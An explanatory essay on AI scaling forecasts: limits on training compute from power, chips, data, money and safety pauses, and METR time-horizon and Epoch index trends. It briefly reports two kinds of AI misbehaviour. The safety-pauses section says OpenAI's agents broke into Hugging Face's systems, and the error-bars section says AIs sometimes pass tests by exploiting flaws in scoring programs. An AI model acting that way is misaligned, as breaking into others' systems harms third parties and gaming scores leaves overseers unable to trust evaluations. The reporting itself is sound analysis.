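Aschenbrenner's time limit depends on how long companies can keep making training runs larger. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Moore's Law, a doubling every two years, is equivalent to 1.41-fold growth a year. Over ten years, a quantity would grow 32-fold at that rate and nearly ten-million-fold at Epoch's, so better chips can account for only a small part of the growth in training compute.

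### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Training compute is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times how long they run. Epoch AI estimated how fast each of these has grown since 2018.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 0.76 |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 0.61 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Together | 3.65 | 1.87 |

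(A direct estimate for the same period gives 4.2-fold growth. The product is lower because some of the figures are missing for many models.)

Individual chips doubled in speed every two years, although transistor density was growing more slowly. Faster chips account for about a quarter of the doublings in training computation. The rest came from using more chips for longer, which takes money but no progress in chip making. Spending on training runs was growing about 2.5-fold a year in 2024, and the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.4-fold annual growth, which roughly agrees with the table.

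Run length is the closest of the three to its limit. A company that starts a run mostly commits itself to the chips and algorithms of that day, while a rival who starts later can use better ones. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a rate g. A run of length L that has to finish on a given date must start L years earlier, so its effective size is proportional to

L·e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI puts yearly progress at threefold for algorithms and 1.35-fold for chips, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, which is 8.6 months. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit in about May 2027. The 90% interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

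Once training runs stop getting longer, the other two factors increase training compute only 2.4-fold a year, and the doubling time rises from about six months to nine and a half. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the world's stock of Nvidia computing power grows at nearly the same rate, 2.3-fold a year. A developer who wants to increase training compute faster than that for long therefore needs a larger share of the world's chips.

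OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so they still have some room to grow by taking a larger share. But they can do this only until they use all of it. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to 100% in about three years.

### The 2024 study

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI in August 2024, examines whether the computation used in the largest AI training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimates the largest run that each constraint would allow in that year. The largest runs in 2024 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so six more years of such growth would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹. A run of that size would be larger than GPT-4's by about the same factor as GPT-4's was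 larger than GPT-2's. The paper measures chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power, and text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Constraint | Available for one run in 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
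| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the delay in each step of training. The steps of a training run have to happen one after another, and each takes longer for a larger model. Beyond a certain size, a run can't finish within nine months, however many chips the company has. This limit is at least 15 times what the trend would reach by 2030, and wiring the chips together differently could raise it.

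Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, limited first by power and then by chips. Like Moore in 1975, they looked for what would stop each part of the trend. Their estimates are cautious partly because they rely on cautious inputs, such as electricity companies' growth forecasts.

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That was more than twice what fourfold growth from the 2024 level would have given. To stay on trend, the largest run would have to reach about 10²⁷ operations by late 2026. Companies disclose too little about their newest models for outsiders to confirm that a run that large has taken place.

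### Electricity and grid connections

The study's power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger, but Sevilla and colleagues expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower numerical precision to double that efficiency, and the run to last three times as long. It would therefore need about 200 times as much power (5,000/24), or roughly 6 gigawatts. That is 0.5% of American generating capacity, but even aluminium smelters rarely need much more than one gigawatt.

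In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate a single site would reach 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028, two years before that much power would be needed, according to the study.

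An earlier extrapolation now looks too slow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that, if this continued, a system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. On the more recent trend, a site would reach 9 gigawatts about a year sooner.

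Delays in getting electricity are a bigger obstacle than its cost. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that paying for new gas-fired power stations would raise developers' hardware costs by about 20%, or 40% by 2030. But in 2024 new American power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, a transmission line took about ten years, and a large transformer could take two. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, so companies can save time by generating power on site. The Colossus data centres have run partly on their own gas turbines.

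Total power demand may become harder to meet than the demand of any one site. The world's AI chips had a combined power of over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If compute grows 2.5-fold and chips become 1.3 to 1.4 times as efficient each year, demand will pass 100 gigawatts by about 2030. Sevilla and colleagues thought adding much more than 100 gigawatts of capacity in the United States would take an unprecedented effort, though American companies built 250 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010.

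### Chips and memory

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs nearly 20 million H100 equivalents. If the largest developer has about a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be around 100 million. The world had between 1.5 and 3.5 million at the start of 2024 and more than 15 million two years later. If the total grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.5 a year, it would pass 100 million in the first half of 2028.

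Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, and customers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

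In 2024, the supply of AI chips was limited by advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and by the production of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough for AI work. Capacity to make the processors themselves was not the bottleneck, since two million Nvidia H100s would have used about 5% of the capacity of TSMC's 5 nm process. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts of growth in high-bandwidth memory output or demand ranged from 45% to 60% a year.

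These percentages are lower than the growth in computing power because each new chip is more powerful. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that computing power per chip grows 44% a year, so 60% more chips gives 2.3 times as much computing power. If individual chips stop improving, the chip constraint tightens even if factories keep expanding at the same rate.

Both steps are still under strain. Micron, one of the three main memory makers, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers to supply larger customers, mainly for AI. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that its customers were still asking for more. At the study's upper bound, if TSMC used all of its most advanced capacity for AI chips, a training run could reach 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ operations. That would support another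 one to three years of fourfold annual growth after 2030, but it would leave none of that capacity for phones and ordinary computers.

Training also has to share chips with paying users. Epoch AI estimated that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it was growing 3.4-fold. By its November figures, capacity had grown faster for long tasks that AI systems carry out on their own, at 4.6-fold in a year. A shortage could leave fewer or more chips for training, because companies might move chips from training to customers, or charge more and buy more chips with the proceeds.

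### Training data

Text puts a different kind of limit on growth because the rate at which people write it doesn't depend on how much AI training needs. Under a widely used rule called Chinchilla scaling, developers increase a model's size and its training data by the same factor. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so if compute quadruples each year, the amount of training text must double each year.

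The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web contained about 500 trillion, excluding duplicates. That is 33 times as much, or about five doublings, so training sets that double every year would use all of the text by about 2029. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, which is close to that pace, though other models produced some of them. Sevilla and colleagues expected the web to grow by only 50% by 2030.

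The estimate for 2030 also includes images and video, which could roughly triple the supply. This is the least certain part of the study, because one image might be worth 2 tokens or 290, and nobody knows how much a model learns about reasoning from video.

Developers can also generate data with AI models. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with code that can be tested. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of the best existing one. Epoch AI had earlier found that letting a model reason step by step takes about ten times as much compute per answer, and improves the answers about as much as tenfold training compute would. By reasoning this way, the existing model can write training data good enough for the new one, using roughly as much compute as the training run itself. This doubles the total compute needed, which delays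 the developer by about six months at the recent rate of compute growth.

If that calculation is right, a shortage of data can delay the trend but not stop it. Sevilla and colleagues called the calculation very speculative and left synthetic data out of their estimates. Models that learn mainly from other models' output can get worse, and an essay or a business plan can't be checked the way a software test checks code.

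### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Most of the increase is for AI. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so at 77% growth their investment would equal all of it in

ln(120,000/725) / ln(1.77) ≈ 9 years

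Four companies can't invest everything the world produces, so the growth rate of their investment has to fall before about 2035. Moore's calculation for the chip industry's revenue was of the same kind and just as certain.

The calculation doesn't give a date for the slowdown, because the ceiling could be at any level below world output. Investors might stop at 1% of world output, which spending would reach in less than a year, or at 10%, which would take about five years. Forecasters can't tell from past spending which ceiling applies. On a logistic curve with all of world output as its ceiling, spending in 2026 would be only 0.6% below the pure exponential.

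*The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that investment by the four largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That is growth of about 60% a year, so the 77% increase planned for 2026 is an acceleration. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that investment by these companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. From then on, investment could grow faster than earnings only if the companies borrowed, sold shares or used savings, and lenders can stop lending in much less time than it takes to build a power station.

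Lenders were still willing to finance AI in 2026. After studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. US investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of national output in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

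*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's scaling would then take until around 2050. With a fixed budget, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, at 1.35-fold to 1.41-fold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes 20 to 23 years, compared with less than five at 4.2-fold a year.

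Sevilla and colleagues point out that the reward for success would also be large. People around the world earn about $60 trillion a year from their work. If AI could do a tenth of that work at the same price, it would bring in $6 trillion a year, about eight times what the four companies planned to invest in 2026. The limit on spending therefore depends on how useful the next models are, which can't be predicted from spending trends.

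### Construction time and safety pauses

The largest data centres take less than two years to go from empty land to operation, so a forecaster can already see most of the sites that will open in the next year or so and needs to extrapolate only beyond that. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In its June 2026 list of planned sites, Colossus 2 is due to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, and no site is due to exceed that until October 2027. The largest site planned for January 2028 has 3.7 million, while the trend would give about 5 million. Unless companies speed up their plans, the record for a single site will grow more slowly than the trend through January 2028.

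This need not slow training straight away. If 1.1 million H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for nine months at 40% of full speed, they perform

1.1 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.4 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²⁸ operations

or about 20 times as many as Grok 4 took. Buildings that already exist could keep the trend going until late 2027, if a company gave one of the largest sites entirely to a single run. Companies can also train one model across several sites, as Google reportedly did with Gemini Ultra.

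In 2026 safety concerns held back training even though chips and money were available. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

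A two-week pause is short compared with a doubling time of about six months. Construction continues during the pause, so a company can make up for it with a larger training run afterwards. A long pause, or a legal limit on the size of runs, would break the trend. The four constraints in the 2024 study did not include pauses or legal limits. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still says growth will probably continue to 2030, but it lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

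### What slower compute growth would do to progress

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects AI progress to slow as compute becomes harder to scale. In February 2026 he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Part of his reasoning is that reinforcement learning could grow much faster than total training compute only because it began as a small part of it. He thought it could grow another tenfold before it matched the compute used in the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Then it could grow only as fast as the total.

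Ord also argues that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models to make good use of longer reasoning. A company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model. By his estimate, developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much reasoning. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks with checkable answers, so he thinks benchmark scores overstate progress on other tasks.

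Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind the comparison are thin, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. This answers the worry that today's abilities will stay expensive, but it is a weaker answer to Ord's point about progress, because the newest abilities can still cost more each year while older ones get cheaper.

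Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing compute. If compute growth fell from 4.2-fold to 2.4-fold a year while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow about 7-fold a year instead of 12.5-fold. Its doubling time would lengthen by less than a third. But algorithms may not improve as fast with less compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

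Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the opposite case, in which compute for experiments is the only thing that limits research. If A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute spent on experiments, they assume that

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) · E^λ

where λ measures how much extra experiments help, and a β above zero means that discoveries get harder. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so A settles at

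growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

In one model, if the growth rate of compute halves, the rate of algorithmic progress soon halves too, and so does the growth rate of METR's time horizon. The time horizon measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person.

If compute growth slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's own spending projections, AI systems would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because systems reach this harder milestone later, so more of the progress has to happen during the slowdown.

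To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small AI models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms throughout. The time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, with an R² of 0.91. But they inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. They do not consider the result decisive, and it does not test the assumption that experiments are the only bottleneck.

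That assumption matters most if AI systems take over the research. Some researchers, including Tom Davidson, think that AI could then speed up its own improvement without any additional chips. In the simplest version of this idea, research effort is proportional to A·E, because better algorithms get more research out of the same hardware. Replacing E with A·E gives

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β+λ) · E^λ

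Even with fixed compute, growth is now hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows once compute stops growing.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, while OpenAI's research compute had grown about 3.3-fold, so λ/β is roughly 1.05, close to this borderline. With Epoch AI's range of twofold to sixfold for algorithmic progress, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5. The ratio measures the returns to experiments, and the returns to additional AI researchers may well be lower if they all have to share the same chips.

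## Is AI ability growing exponentially?

Exponential growth in training compute does not show that AI ability grows exponentially, because compute is only an input. Most forecasters who want a trend in ability itself use the time horizon, a measure that METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, introduced in March 2025. On METR's tasks, the horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and since 2024 it has grown faster than METR first estimated. The implications for other kinds of work, including AI research, are much less certain.

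### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested AIs on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. For example, picking out the right type of file from a list of four takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a trading program run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. They estimated the length of 21 tasks. Each AI attempted each task about eight times, and software scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

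For each AI, METR fits a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of task length. The resulting curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the AI completes a task of length t. The regression finds the h and β that best match the successes and failures. At t = h the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which p is 80%, called the 80% horizon, equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6. The curve then gives a 40% chance on a 24-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of 70 minutes.

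A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work alone. AIs are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is also an average, and results vary widely between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

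Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading AI's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached about 110 minutes. The fitted line shows the horizon doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month, in about mid-2029. They also noticed that recent AIs were above the line, and that using only the trend since 2024 would move that date to 2027 or even late 2026.

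### How the 207-day trend did

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of 228 tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 has a horizon of 60 minutes. A year of growth at the original rate gives

60 × 2^(365/207) ≈ 204 minutes, or 3.4 hours

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, measured 11 hours and 59 minutes, three and a half times the forecast. Going from one hour to twelve in a year requires doubling about every 100 days. The table shows the values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

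| AI | Released | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |

Between the two measurements, METR corrected a statistical mistake. Until 3 March 2026, its software included a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. The mistake did not cause the overrun, because the 60-minute figure predates the correction and the 12-hour figure already includes it. The gap would look larger without the correction.

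Other adjustments also leave the result above the forecast. Using only tasks METR has kept private lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7.2 hours, allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths lowers it to about 7.6 hours, and doing both lowers it to 5.3 hours. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its confidence interval, 106 minutes, the trend would have predicted 6.0 hours, half the measured value.

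The old trend was much more accurate at 80% reliability. Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 10 to 15 minutes. They estimated that 80% horizons double every 204 days, which gives a forecast of 35 to 52 minutes a year later. Claude Opus 4.6 measured about 70 minutes. Much of the growth beyond the old trend is therefore in long tasks that the AI completes only about half the time. But the difference between the 50% and 80% results depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

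The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. When METR moved to the larger set, its estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, for much the same reason Ord gives.

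Forecasters have also been too cautious about AIs that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers who measured time horizons under this restriction made a median forecast that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly all the test tasks, but even the bottom of the wider uncertainty range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

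### The sigmoid that had already turned

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the opposite forecast from the same data. They fitted a logistic (sigmoid) curve to the horizons of 15 leading AIs and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so their inflection date of 6 June 2025 implies a ceiling. On METR's original tasks, which they used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. A straight line between the two gives 103 minutes on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The 207-day trend happened to predict the same horizon for February 2026. The curve's mean squared error was 27, so it typically missed the data by about five minutes, and this estimate of the ceiling should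 be close.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same original tasks. METR published that figure on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but the preprint's data stop at an OpenAI system from November. The confidence interval was very wide, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this one result did not refute the curve. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 20 February, using the newer tasks, which tend to give recent AIs higher values. Raising the curve's ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose on the newer tasks, would bring it to only 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval starting at 5.3 hours.

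Early logistic fits tend to put the ceiling too low, and Ge and colleagues made this worse by minimising squared errors in minutes. An error of five minutes is 3% of the horizon of the newest system in their data but nearly all of GPT-4's, so the years in which horizons grew from seconds to minutes hardly affected the fit. The curve's shape depended mostly on AIs from the last year or so, whose horizons, plotted in minutes, lie close to a straight line, like the middle of a sigmoid. METR fits the logarithms of horizons instead, so a doubling from two seconds to four counts as much as one from two hours to four. It declines to fit a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown and because tiny changes in early data can move the ceiling enormously.

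### A product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second curve, which has held up better. It treats ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow a sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The reasoning term applies only to AIs trained to reason, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024. In the fitted model, base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

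They support this idea with a theorem. Take k technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced, at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, with α at least 2, and multiply their sigmoids together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each sigmoid grows like e^x until its inflection point and then stays close to 1. Growth rates add when quantities are multiplied, so before time zero the product grows like e^(kx). Each technology that levels off takes 1 away from the growth rate. With three technologies the rate falls from 3 to 2, then to 1, and finally to zero. Between the inflection points, f(x) is roughly

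exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

with a growth rate of k − x/α, which declines steadily. After the last inflection point, f stays between 1/4 and 1. A forecaster who saw only part of this history could easily take it for an exponential.

But the growth rate of this product can only fall, whereas METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024. The fitted curve can speed up because its reasoning term is added to 1, so a new technology can raise the growth rate when it arrives. As with cascading S-curves in general, whether growth then continues depends on whether another equally important technology arrives. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the data whether one will.

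The result for Claude Opus 4.6 counts equally against the two-part curve and METR's original trend, since the two still matched in February 2026 and both were too low. Only AIs released after July can test the predicted plateau. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's first results with much longer tasks. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. That is evidence against a plateau, though it covers only a few months.

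Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. They said they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their simple sigmoid failed, which shows that it was more fragile than METR's line, but their point that growth may depend on further breakthroughs still holds.

### Few long tasks and wide error bars

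The newest horizons are the least certain. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only 5 of those. No task is longer than 30 hours. The best AIs had horizons of one to four hours during 2025, but only 14 tasks fell in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Thomas Kwa, who led the original study, wrote for METR (2026) that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

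Because there are so few long tasks, results on easy ones can distort the estimate. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve gives almost no chance of failure on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

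When an AI succeeds on most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder*, an October 2026 paper that extends METR's trend to working months and years, leaves out all AIs above that level. This is sensible for accuracy, but it removes the newest points, so the fitted line cannot show whether the trend has recently changed.

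Cheating is another source of uncertainty. An AI can sometimes get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, without doing the task. METR uses software to look for such runs, has people review them, and changes the scores where it decides the AI cheated. If these changes lowered the success rate at the horizon from 50% to 35%, and the rest of the curve to match, they would cut the horizon by almost two-thirds on a curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's.

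The trend over several years is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AIs, every horizon will be too high, but the slope will hardly change. If horizons double every four months, even a tenfold overestimate would move the date for reaching a given level by only about 13 months. Short-term changes in the slope are harder to measure. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, another LessWrong post, points out that the confidence intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. Tom Cunningham of METR has warned that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

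The measure also covers only self-contained tasks with clear goals, while real projects often depend on prior knowledge of the people and code involved. When METR tried its method on a few of its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AIs did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

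### Exponential on which scale?

METR's line is straight only because METR measures AI ability by how long tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 26 AIs to examine how well that time corresponds to difficulty for AIs. In METR's regression, each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

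Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, mainly for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. The two researchers do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks longer than a day. If it levels off for a stretch, a small gain in ability would look like a huge jump in the horizon.

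They also plotted their estimates of ability directly, without converting them into human time. They then rescaled each ability α as 2^(u + vα), choosing u and v to match METR's graph as closely as possible. The two sets of points were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. The same AIs' growth is therefore exponential on a graph of 2^(u + vα) and linear on a graph of α.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index plots ability in the second way. It combines many tests into one score without converting results into hours, using a statistical model in which an AI's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167. The best score grew more slowly before September 2024,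 and since then it has risen in a nearly straight line by about 14 points a year.

Epoch AI's index and METR's graph are consistent with each other. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the odds of success is β × (log h − log t), so the logarithm of the horizon h plays the same role as the score in Epoch AI's index. When the score rises by a constant amount each year, h grows by a constant factor. If horizons double every four months, each doubling corresponds to a little under five points on the index.

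A simple calculation shows how steady progress can turn into exponential growth in task length. Suppose that a task has n steps and an AI gets each one right with probability s. It completes the whole task with probability sⁿ, which is 50% when

n = ln 0.5 / ln s ≈ 0.69 / (1 − s)

At 99% accuracy per step, the AI can manage about 69 steps, and at 99.5% it can manage 138. Each halving of the error rate doubles the number of steps, even though accuracy rises by less each time. Sinha and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Ge and colleagues cite, used this compounding to explain how small gains per step can produce exponential growth in task length. The formula is only an illustration, because real AIs can notice and correct their mistakes.

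Doubling the horizon therefore does not make an AI twice as capable. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) extends METR's 80% horizons and concludes that AI in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4. Extending the Epoch Capabilities Index to the same year and dividing by GPT-4's score gives a factor of about 1.7, which is just as meaningless because the index's zero point is arbitrary. The paper's calculation does support the claim that AIs in 2030 might complete tasks 5,000 times as long as GPT-4 could, if the trend holds and if tasks of that length are comparable to the ones METR uses.

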